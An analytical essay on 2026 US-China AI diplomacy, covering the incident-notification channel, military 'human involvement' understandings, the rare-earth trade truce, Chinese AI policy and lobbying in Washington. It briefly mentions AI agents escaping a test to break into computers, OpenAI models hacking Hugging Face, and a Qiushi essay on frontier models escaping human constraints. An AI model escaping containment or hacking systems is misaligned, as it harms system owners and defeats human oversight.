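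Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. A source cited in a Reuters report in ThePrint said American officials were worried about a future Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos, and wanted to discuss Chinese companies' alleged copying of American models.

Xi's visit ran from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments published very similar accounts of what it achieved on AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Each government announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, another exchange by or in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House said both sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement kept the term AI.

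The channel resembles the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but much less is settled about its use. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. The published wording also does not name the officials who would send or receive a warning. For example, if an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into computers in Shanghai, the wording would not settle whether Washington had to report it, how soon or to whom. The two governments separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*.

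Trump spent much of that fortnight rejecting limits in public. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States would not accept any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his talks with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). A few hours later, standing beside him at the White House, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Within a week of Xi's departure, Trump had turned down calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2 October 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). He also announced the voluntary accord with six American companies.

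These statements are partly compatible. Trump could accept the channel and still refuse any limit on development, because reporting an accident to a rival doesn't require a government to slow down. But rejecting work with China on AI safety is harder to reconcile with having agreed to a small amount of it a few days earlier. Either Trump thought the channel too minor to count, or Bessent was pursuing a policy that Trump did not much care about.

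The dialogue is also easy to count more than once. Beijing announced it in May, officials held what China called the first session in September, and the two leaders formally established it a few days later. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Bessent as saying that the countries had launched it. Most of these steps followed from the decision in May, and only the incident channel added much to it.

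### Shenzhen and the "minimum guardrails"

Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they were both very interested in superintelligence but had not discussed a definition. The scope of the guardrails is unclear because Trump's administration uses "superintelligence" to refer to all AI.

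Bessent gave a more definite account the next day, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But he described the understanding in three different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without human involvement. The last version is by far the weakest, because a general who ordered an attack would satisfy it even if a swarm of drones then chose every target.

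EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology as a whole under human control. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. The American account emphasises a narrow military promise between the two governments, while the Chinese account emphasises a general principle that Xi had also stated in Washington.

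The new understanding covers far more weapons than the Lima statement but sets a weaker standard. Lima's term, human "control", suggests that someone can still intervene, whereas human "involvement" could mean a single approval at the start. The White House announced the Lima wording on behalf of both governments, while Bessent was on television paraphrasing a conversation.

Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing to let it use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. Nine months later, Trump accepted a restriction from Xi on a similar subject. The Pentagon had objected to a supplier setting the terms, so the two positions don't strictly conflict. But they suggest that the administration cared more about who imposed a limit than about losing military speed to China.

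### Tariffs and rare earths at the same table

The AI talks took place alongside a much larger negotiation over trade. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and electronics, in response to Trump's tariffs. Trump and Xi agreed to a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, that October. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China promised to "effectively eliminate" its controls on these metals. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) gives the truce's new expiry date as 10 January 2027.

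| Meeting | Tariffs and purchases | Rare earths | End of the truce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busan, October 2025 | Truce on new tariffs | China promises to remove its controls | November 2026 |
| Beijing, May 2026 | New Board of Trade; China to buy at least $17 billion of farm goods a year | China promises to address shortages of yttrium, scandium and other metals | Unchanged |
| Washington, September 2026 | More work on cutting tariffs on about $30 billion of goods from each side | Washington still wants shipments to return to "appropriate levels" | Extended to 10 January 2027 |
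| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Discussion, but the tariff cuts not final | No new terms announced | Left for a meeting in Miami in December |

China had the stronger position on rare earths, since Washington had to ask for the same metals at meeting after meeting. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, writes in the DigiChina forum that the Beijing summit was mainly meant to reaffirm a pledge from Busan. Each side had pledged not to take steps the other saw as a major escalation, especially American controls on chips and chipmaking machines and Chinese controls on rare earths. He thinks the two leaders failed to reaffirm the pledge.

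This pledge is the clearest link between AI and the truce. If Washington held back new chip controls to protect its supply of rare earths, it gave up some of its power to slow China's AI companies in order to keep American factories running. That would help explain why the controls on chipmaking equipment had hardly changed since Biden. A government racing for dominance might also make this trade for a while, because it needs rare earths for its own weapons and electronics, but it should use that time to find other suppliers.

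There is much less evidence that the United States offered chips in return for promises about AI safety. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. The US trade representative had said after the Beijing summit that the two sides did not discuss chip controls there. In November Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy. The Commerce Department had tightened Chinese access to chips abroad three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

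Beijing may have valued the AI talks partly as a way to stabilise relations with Washington. Geopolitechs describes China's approach to the 2024 Geneva meeting as part of a wider effort to do so, much as the two countries had used talks on climate change. Washington could have had the same motive in 2026, with a truce about to expire. That would also make the channel fragile, because if trade talks collapsed in January, an AI dialogue run by trade officials could easily collapse with them.

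### Rivals can agree on limits

A supporter of the race reading can reasonably answer that rivals also cooperate on safety. Werbach notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to prevent accidental nuclear escalation, restrain the spread of nuclear weapons and limit chemical and biological ones while remaining adversaries. Both understood that a launch caused by a misunderstanding would be a disaster for them. Werbach sees the safety of frontier models as the modern equivalent. A guest on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) similarly said that dialogue on AI and national security rests on mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

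The 2026 agreements fit this pattern quite well. Bessent's protocol on non-state actors resembles an agreement against nuclear proliferation, since it would keep powerful models from everyone except the two leading countries and their companies. The incident channel would make Washington less likely to mistake a runaway Chinese model for a deliberate attack. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American companies needed to stay ahead. Neither country has given up AI that is useful for hacking or for disrupting an enemy's systems, and Werbach doubts that either would.

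On the other interpretation, American officials were responding to events. The talks resumed after Mythos, and the channel for incidents came after a summer when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Treasury ran the talks because it was already negotiating with Beijing, and the president contradicted his negotiator. The Beijing summit also produced the phrase "strategic stability" to describe the whole relationship. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". Such phrases are convenient for governments that have no settled aim, as well as for those that want to hide one.

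Three details would separate these interpretations better than the fact that the two sides talked.

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed to the UN Security Council that governments begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then develop ways to verify each other's compliance. Verification could involve inspectors in American data centres, who could learn things that help Chinese companies. If the US government accepted that risk, it would show that it sometimes put safety ahead of keeping its lead over China in AI. None of the three meetings produced an announced inspection system.

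In September, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss how fast companies build more powerful models. The governments announced no limit on development, and Beijing had called the American industry's own proposal for a slowdown fearmongering, according to Stan. An American government racing for dominance should refuse a cap at the level of the best American models, because it would let Chinese companies catch up, but might gladly sign a freeze that preserved the American lead by holding each country where it stood.

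If Trump had relaxed the chip controls in exchange for a Chinese promise on AI safety, that would have directly contradicted the denial version of the race reading. It would have been weaker evidence against the market version, whose supporters want to sell China chips anyway.

Invented probabilities again help to show how weak the talks are as evidence. If a racing government would hold talks like these with a probability of 0.6, and a government that was muddling through with a probability of 0.7, the talks favour muddling through by a factor of about 1.17. If, once talks had begun, the chance of a verified cap that let China catch up were 0.02 for the racing government and 0.10 for the other, such a cap would favour muddling through by five to one. Its absence favours the race reading by only 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, because neither kind of government is likely to agree to one. Together,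 the talks and the absence of a cap would move someone from even odds to about 52 per cent for muddling through.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and they still have to settle the tariff cuts and the truce. If Trump relaxed the chip controls at that meeting to secure rare earths, that would be far better evidence against the denial version than anything the two presidents have said about AI safety.

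## China's own AI policy and whether Beijing is racing

American officials describe AI as a race between two countries. Chinese leaders also want to lead, but most of their orders since 2023 concern how people use AI rather than who builds the most powerful model. Beijing shows many signs of racing to make Chinese technology the one the world runs on, but few signs of racing to reach superintelligence first.

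### What the plans ask for

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal for China to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to this plan. The goal is good evidence that Beijing wants to lead, but the State Council set it five years before ChatGPT, when few officials anywhere expected AI to match human abilities soon.

China's internet regulator and six other agencies issued rules on generative AI in July 2023, and the rules took effect on 15 August. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must keep the chatbot's answers in line with "core socialist values". If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. A draft published in April was stricter. In the final version, officials exempted developers that do not serve the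 public and softened a requirement that training data be accurate.

These rules are evidence against the view that Beijing is racing, by the same test applied to Washington. They slow Chinese developers and have almost no effect on American ones, since companies such as OpenAI do not offer their chatbots in China. Biden's order only required developers to report on their models, while Beijing has required them to get something close to permission since 2023, mainly because the Communist Party wants to control what people read. Officials softened the draft to reduce the burden on developers but kept that control.

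In August 2025 the State Council turned to spreading AI through the economy with a programme known as AI Plus, which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) sets targets for the adoption of smart devices and AI agents of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Geopolitechs lists public money, patient private investment and a flexible approach to regulation among the other measures.

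These targets measure use, so China could meet them with models well behind the best American ones. Transformer found no reference in AI Plus to AGI or superintelligence. The March 2026 five-year plan does mention general AI, but only to say that the country will explore its "development paths".

Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for global AI governance in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the White House published its Action Plan. Li called for common technical standards and for AI that is safe, controllable and fair. According to Jin and colleagues, the plan also encourages countries to share open-source AI. The plan contrasted sharply with Washington's talk of dominance, and it suited a government that wanted more influence over international rules. In 2026 China founded a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai.

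### A slow law and a warning about survival

On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, said the government would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and promised safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) notes that China still has no single national law on AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that work on one began in mid-2023.

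Chinese regulators dealt with one problem at a time. Their rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, those on deepfakes in January 2023 and those on chatbots that August. This fits the incremental policymaking that Lindblom described, even though China's one-party government has a published goal for 2030 and faces few of the obstacles that Congress and the states put in Trump's way.

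The Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a much starker warning on 16 November. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The article also warned that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival.

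The essay's remedies are modest by comparison. Qing Yuan wants governments to start with uncontroversial subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and to build trust from there. Qing Yuan also attacks unnamed countries for repeated rounds of export controls, so the warning is also an argument against American chip policy. But 11 days later, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) repeated the passage about survival on the journal's website without the attack on export controls, so the editors evidently thought the danger deserved attention for its own sake.

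Other Chinese bodies had expressed similar concerns. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, said in The Paper's *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026) that a Chinese safety framework published that September listed loss of control as a risk. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official statements, including a call to "ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur".

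A government can fear losing control of AI and still race to build it. Biden's officials also worried about dangerous AI, yet they tried to keep the largest possible lead. Beijing's actions on funding, chips and metals are better evidence of its aims than its fear of losing control.

### Public money for chips and computing

China's state chip fund dates from 2014 and raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for its third round in 2024. Caixin reported in October 2026 that a separate national AI fund of 60 billion yuan had invested in several projects. It also reported that an 800-billion-yuan programme of state-backed finance, whose priorities included the digital economy and AI, had been completed.

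The chip fund mainly serves self-reliance. Jin and colleagues find that the five-year plan for 2016 to 2020 already included technological self-reliance among its national priorities, so Beijing had this aim before Washington banned sales of the best chips, though American controls made it more urgent. The broader financing looks more like an effort to raise growth, since much of it can go to projects that have little to do with frontier models.

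Chinese officials have not gathered the country's computing power into one large project. Transformer considers this step necessary for any serious state effort to build AGI, and a government with fewer good chips than its rival would have a particular reason to take it. Chinese developers have also had much less private money than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

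### Turning away Nvidia's chips

Beijing's treatment of Nvidia is harder to reconcile with a race to superintelligence. In July 2025, about two weeks after Washington said it would again allow sales of the H20, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, citing American proposals to put tracking features in exported chips. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. They let in only limited numbers of the much faster H200, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November 2026.

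By Nvidia's figures, 600,000 H200s can perform about 1.2 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations a second. A laboratory running them all at 40 per cent of capacity would take about two and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the training threshold for reporting under Biden's order. No laboratory could have linked all these chips so easily, but a government that expected AGI within a few years and wanted it first would have been very reluctant to leave them there.

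Self-reliance explains the decision well. Americans who support selling the H200 to China hope it will take customers from Huawei. Beijing seems to have expected the same effect and acted to prevent it. This works against growth in the short run, because Chinese companies need more computing power than they have.

Chinese companies could also rent better chips abroad, so Beijing gave up less by refusing the H200. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose a government racing to AGI would have a 0.1 probability of blocking the chips, and one that put its own chip industry first would have a 0.6 probability. The block would then favour the second explanation by six to one. If access to rented chips raises the first probability to 0.25, the ratio falls to 2.4 to one.

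The American rule of November 2026 may cut off many of these rentals after 17 February 2027, which should help settle the question. If it does cut them off and Beijing still keeps the H200s out, self-reliance will look like the stronger aim. If Beijing suddenly lets them in, its earlier refusal probably depended on having better chips elsewhere.

### Rare earths as a bargaining tool

China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths in April 2025, in response to Trump's tariffs. In October it extended the requirement to some goods made abroad with Chinese materials and announced case-by-case review of exports meant for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. These limits could have hurt the American AI industry directly, because chipmaking machines contain rare-earth magnets.

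Beijing suspended the October rules within weeks, under the truce that Trump and Xi agreed in Busan. If Beijing had mainly wanted to slow American AI, it would have been reluctant to give them up for a pause in the tariff dispute. The controls make more sense as a way to protect Chinese exports and deter Washington from imposing new technology restrictions. China kept the earlier licences, and American officials were still complaining about shortages in 2026, so Beijing can apply the same pressure again.

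### Why China encourages open models

Many of the best Chinese models have open weights. Alibaba released more than 100 such models in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have also released open-weight models. Companies do this for commercial reasons, but the government encourages it. AI Plus calls for a thriving open-source ecosystem, and at the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi urged countries to support open-source development.

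Jin and colleagues argue that openness makes China less vulnerable to American restrictions, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep using and changing it whatever Washington does. To test the idea, they counted how often developers copied language-model projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to work on them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies rose by 143 per 1,000 projects associated with China and by 12 per 1,000 associated with the United States. The timing fits their argument, though the release of popular Chinese models in the same period could explain some of the difference.

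Openness also helps Chinese technology spread. Zhang (张, 2026), in *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, cites data showing that weekly use of Chinese models had overtaken use of American ones on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. The figures cover only that service's customers, who may care more about price than most. Beijing nevertheless presents the result as both a success for Chinese exports and a benefit to poorer countries.

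Releasing an open model is a sensible way to compete for users but an odd way to race to superintelligence, because American laboratories can download the model and study how it works.

| Conduct | Self-reliance | Economic growth | Victory over the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips and computing | Main purpose of the chip fund | Likely purpose of the broader finance | Possible, but no central AGI project |
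| Discouraging H20 and H200 purchases | Main purpose | Harmful in the short run | Harmful to an early win; could help in a long contest |
| Limits on rare earths | Deters new American controls | Protects exports from tariffs | Weak; Beijing suspended the limits on chips and AI |
| Support for open-weight models | Reduces dependence on American models | Makes AI cheaper to adopt | Wins users, but shares technology with rivals |

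### Ó hÉigeartaigh's case against the race story

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the governance of frontier AI at the University of Cambridge, examines the narrative that China is trying to build superintelligence before the United States and turn it into lasting dominance. He concludes that this narrative "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

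*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage in which he sets out the assumptions behind the strongest version of the race, including that AI can speed up AI research and that a lead eventually becomes permanent. He thinks it plausible that AI will reach such a point, but he objects to the claim that China is already racing towards it.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and that its leaders had not made AGI a national target. They also found no sign of a huge state project to build it, whereas an American commission had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024. On their account, the real race is among American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

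Several publications support this view, but they are not fully independent of each other. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind much of the Transformer article, and Rendall and colleagues rely partly on his work. Public documents cannot rule out a secret programme, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not appear to be racing in public.

The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all declared AGI an ambition. A sceptic could add that China would race if it had enough chips, and that American controls explain its interest in cheaper, more practical uses of AI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, partly agrees, saying that the focus on adoption suits a country with strong industry and plentiful data. But a shortage cannot explain why Beijing kept out chips that Washington was willing to sell.

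The claim that Chinese leaders are not thinking about AGI has weakened since Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote about it in 2025. By November 2026 a leading Party journal was discussing an intelligence explosion, but it described one as a danger and did not call on China to be the first to cause one.

### The case for a Chinese bid to lead

Other analysts do see two governments racing. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes one barely controlled race among a handful of companies and another between two superpowers. Huanqiu's *重大部署!中国“人工智能+”行动“路线图”来了*, a state-media account of AI Plus, calls AI a new focus of international competition and an engine of growth.

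Beijing's targets support this view more than its statements about rivalry do. In *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, a Chinese policy translated by CSET, officials promise a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that China has led work on 29 general standards and 49 for particular uses, such as smart cities and manufacturing. Standards can favour the companies whose methods they adopt, and the White House complained in its Action Plan about Chinese influence over them.

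These efforts resemble the market version of the race reading, with the countries reversed. Beijing wants Chinese factories to make the chips, foreign companies to use Chinese models and international bodies to adopt Chinese standards. If Washington is racing for dominance in this sense, so is Beijing. Blocking Nvidia chips is then consistent with the 2017 goal, because a country that expects a long contest can accept slower progress now in return for its own supply of chips later.

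This is a good argument that China is competing, but it does not refute Ó hÉigeartaigh's narrower claim. China can try to lead in factories, exports and standards without trying to build superintelligence first. It may not need to be first, either. According to an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Chinese laboratories are "doggedly in pursuit" and can be expected to follow closely if an American company reaches superintelligence. A country that can copy an advance within months has less reason to spend money on reaching it first.

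### Racing against a rival who is not

Washington could be racing even if Beijing is not, because a mistaken belief about a rival can influence policy. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and this fear helped drive a large American build-up. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful.

In AI, too, China's conduct shows whether American officials describe their rival accurately, but not whether that description guides their decisions. Ó hÉigeartaigh could therefore be entirely right about Beijing without weakening the case that a race for dominance explains Washington's policy. The test of that explanation is whether American officials changed course when they learned something about China.

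DeepSeek's R1 model was used to justify revoking Biden's AI order, but it didn't cause the revocation, which the Republican platform had promised in 2024. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, and David Sacks then said that the model had proved Trump right to do so.

American beliefs about China can also change what China does. Rendall and colleagues warn that Beijing may feel compelled to race if it concludes that Washington already is. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the White House published the Action Plan. At a meeting there, one Chinese participant pointed to the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, and said it made arguing for safety guardrails in China very hard.

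## Three other explanations: lobbying, deal-making and rival officials

If Beijing is not racing to build superintelligence, American officials must have got the idea of a race from somewhere else. Technology companies supplied much of it, so their influence might explain American policy better than either a race or muddling through. Two other possible explanations are that officials are selling access to American technology, and that officials are rivals, so policy depends on which of them controls a decision.

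### How the race story reached Washington

Transformer traces the story to China's 2017 plan for AI. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

Companies with quite different aims went on to cite competition with China. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, cited China in arguing for a larger military AI budget, and both won large defence contracts. In 2024 a campaign backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a proposed safety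 law would "let China take the lead on AI".

Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen described a similar pattern in their 1972 theory of organisations, in which people often carry a favourite solution around until they find a problem to attach it to. A race with China was a problem that suited nearly every solution. Samm Sacks of New America calls it an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. That is an exaggeration, since supporters of the moratorium on state AI laws invoked China and still lost by 99 votes to 1.

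People who believed the story also helped spread it. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that the United States was unprepared for Chinese competition in AI. It called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Several of the officials who worked on the 2022 chip controls had come from CSET, a Georgetown research centre that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, had helped to fund. Transformer discloses that the foundation, since renamed, is also its main funder.

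Trump's advisers came from a different circle than Biden's. Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz and Michael Kratsios a managing director at Scale AI. Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction", and David Sacks defined winning the race as a world that runs on American technology. This helps explain how the same idea of a race could justify both Biden's chip ban and Trump's chip sales.

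This is weaker evidence that companies changed anyone's mind. Each president chose advisers from the circle whose views already suited him, and would have chosen others if his instincts had been different. The companies and foundations around that circle then gained influence.

### What Nvidia spent and what it lost

Nvidia spent little on lobbying before Trump returned to office. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts its spending at $4.9 million in 2025, seven times as much as the year before, which implies about $700,000 in 2024. According to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), the $1.9 million Nvidia spent between July and September 2025 was its first quarterly total above $1 million.

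Nvidia's extra lobbying is a poor explanation for the H20 decision, because the administration agreed to those sales in mid-July, when that expensive quarter had barely begun. The lobbying may still have helped Nvidia win approval for the H200 in December.

Lobbying money alone is unlikely to have decided either case. Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than five times as much as Nvidia, and Congress still refused to stop states from regulating AI. Nvidia's lobbying budget for the whole year was $4.9 million, which was tiny compared with what it stood to gain. It sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in a single quarter.

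Access probably mattered more. Jensen Huang spoke to Trump often. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, talked to government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, several times a day. Teter also helped run a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million. Some of the lobbying went through the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents many chip companies, so it is unclear how much of the money was Nvidia's.

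Yet Nvidia did not get the most valuable decision Huang is known to have sought from Trump. The Decoder's *Trump advisers block plan to ease Nvidia chip exports to China* describes how Huang lobbied to sell Blackwell chips to China, and how Trump planned to raise the request with Xi Jinping in Busan in October 2025. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, opposed the idea, as did Lutnick and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Trump then did not raise the chips at the meeting, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint, which put the potential sales at tens of billions of dollars.

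OpenAI and Anthropic spent record amounts on lobbying between April and June 2026, a total of $3.17 million. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* reports that Anthropic spent more than Nvidia. In June the government forced Anthropic's newest models offline and asked OpenAI to hold back its own. The lobbying didn't protect either company. This doesn't show that lobbying backfires, because companies may lobby harder when they are already in trouble.

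Anyone who explains AI policy by company influence also has to name the influential company before the decision, or the explanation predicts nothing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia has called them "misguided", so whatever Washington decides about chips will please one of them and could be attributed to that company's influence afterwards.

### Is access for sale?

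According to the deal-making explanation, officials are pursuing deals rather than trying to beat China. Bauerle Danzman argues that the Trump administration has no coherent strategy for competing in technology and is auctioning access to it. When officials decide case by case instead of following a fixed rule, they can bargain over each approval. Companies and foreign governments then offer revenue or investment to get what they want. Companies also learn that spending on lobbying may benefit them more than spending on research.

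Firm rules make this kind of bargaining harder, because a president cannot easily trade away a security limit that officials have justified and published. Bauerle Danzman therefore sees the loss of expert staff as part of the same pattern. In January 2026 the administration pushed out the head of the BIS office that protects technology supply chains. A Biden rule against Chinese software and hardware in American cars remained in force, but BIS had lost much of its ability to enforce it. The Commerce Department also dropped planned limits on Chinese drones.

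Bauerle Danzman draws on *The Age of Kleptocracy* (Cooley and Nexon, 2026), which makes the much stronger claim that the main purpose of Trump's foreign policy is to enrich him and a small circle of relatives, friends and loyalists, and to raise his status. On this view, analysts go wrong as soon as they ask which national interest the policy serves. Cooley and Nexon describe a method called "transactional bundling", in which officials combine diplomacy, investment pledges and private business in one large package, making it hard for outsiders to tell what anyone gave in return for what.

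Nvidia's payments go to the Treasury as the government's share, first 15 and then 25 per cent. They are good evidence that the administration charged for access, but they do not show that any official became richer.

The evidence of private gain comes mainly from the agreement to sell chips to the United Arab Emirates. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both the company that was to receive the chips and MGX, an investment firm. Around the time of the agreement, MGX bought $2 billion of a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to keep a steady value. Its issuer was World Liberty Financial, whose co-founders include Trump, his envoy Steve Witkoff and several of their sons. Stablecoin issuers usually invest the buyers' money and keep the interest. At 4 per cent, for example, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year.

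Cooley and Nexon infer a connection from the timing and the people on both sides. The White House responded that Witkoff did not directly help broker the chip deal, and World Liberty said that he had "never used his government position to benefit" the company. The purchase and the family ties establish a serious conflict of interest, but they do not show why the administration approved the sale. An official could profit from a decision made for policy reasons, and an administration that wanted the Gulf to depend on American chips might have approved the same sale.

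Deal-making should explain policy poorly where officials had nothing to sell or turned money down. The refusal to allow Blackwell sales in October 2025 is a good test. If Nvidia had sold China $20 billion of these chips on the terms already agreed for the H20, the Treasury would have received $3 billion, five times its share of Nvidia's highest known quarterly H200 sales. Trump might have been waiting for a better price, but in early December 2026 BIS still applied a presumption of denial to those chips.

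Other decisions brought in no money. The November 2026 rule on data centres included no fee, and it threatened some of Nvidia's sales. The administration gave up tariff revenue when it exempted computers for AI companies. The order to suspend Fable 5 cost Anthropic, a large American company, money without raising any for the government.

Cooley and Nexon could answer that personal rule has uses besides profit. They place Trump among leaders who use public offices to reward supporters and punish rivals, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic fits that description fairly well. But if the theory covers profit, status, reward and punishment, few decisions could count against it. It also doesn't explain policy under Biden, whose officials asked for no share of Nvidia's revenue.

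### Who controls the decision

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison used the Cuban missile crisis to compare three ways of explaining what a government does. The first treats the government as one person pursuing an aim, as the race reading does. The second explains its actions by the routines that large organisations follow. The third treats a decision as the result of bargaining among officials with different duties, information and ambitions, which may produce an outcome that none of them would have chosen alone.

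Allison wrote, for example, that President Kennedy had ordered American missiles removed from Turkey before the crisis, but that the State Department dropped the matter after Turkey objected, and that Kennedy was angry to find the missiles still there. Later historians doubted that Kennedy had ever given a firm order.

The same doubt applies to an episode in 2026. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) drew on six people who had heard or been briefed on the discussions. They said that Trump approved action in May, in August and again on 5 November against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and that Lutnick's Commerce Department failed to carry it out each time.

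On 5 November, the sources said, several cabinet members pressed Lutnick in the White House Situation Room. Lutnick seemed to agree, then said he needed to check with the president. The group went to the Oval Office that afternoon. Lutnick warned that the restrictions would "start a trade war with China", but Trump called Elon Musk, who supported them, and then told the officials to go ahead. Outside, Lutnick offered to develop some options. Commerce did not blacklist Megaspeed, the main company under suspicion, until 23 November.

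The Commerce Department denied that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick. The story also favours Lutnick's opponents, some of whom may have been its sources. *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026) quotes Trump telling reporters on 16 November, 11 days after the supposed decision, "I'll make a decision, but I understand very well both sides." Trump may have been talking about wider limits on China, or have approved the action without much conviction.

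The blacklist's process helps to explain the delay. *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) describes a committee led by Commerce that includes the State, Defense and Energy Departments. When other officials warned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, about Megaspeed, he said the decision was Lutnick's. By 11 November, Commerce had gone more than a year without adding a company to the list. An official who leads the process can get their way by not acting, so opponents have to keep returning to the president or find another route. Bessent's side eventually took another route when the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule themselves.

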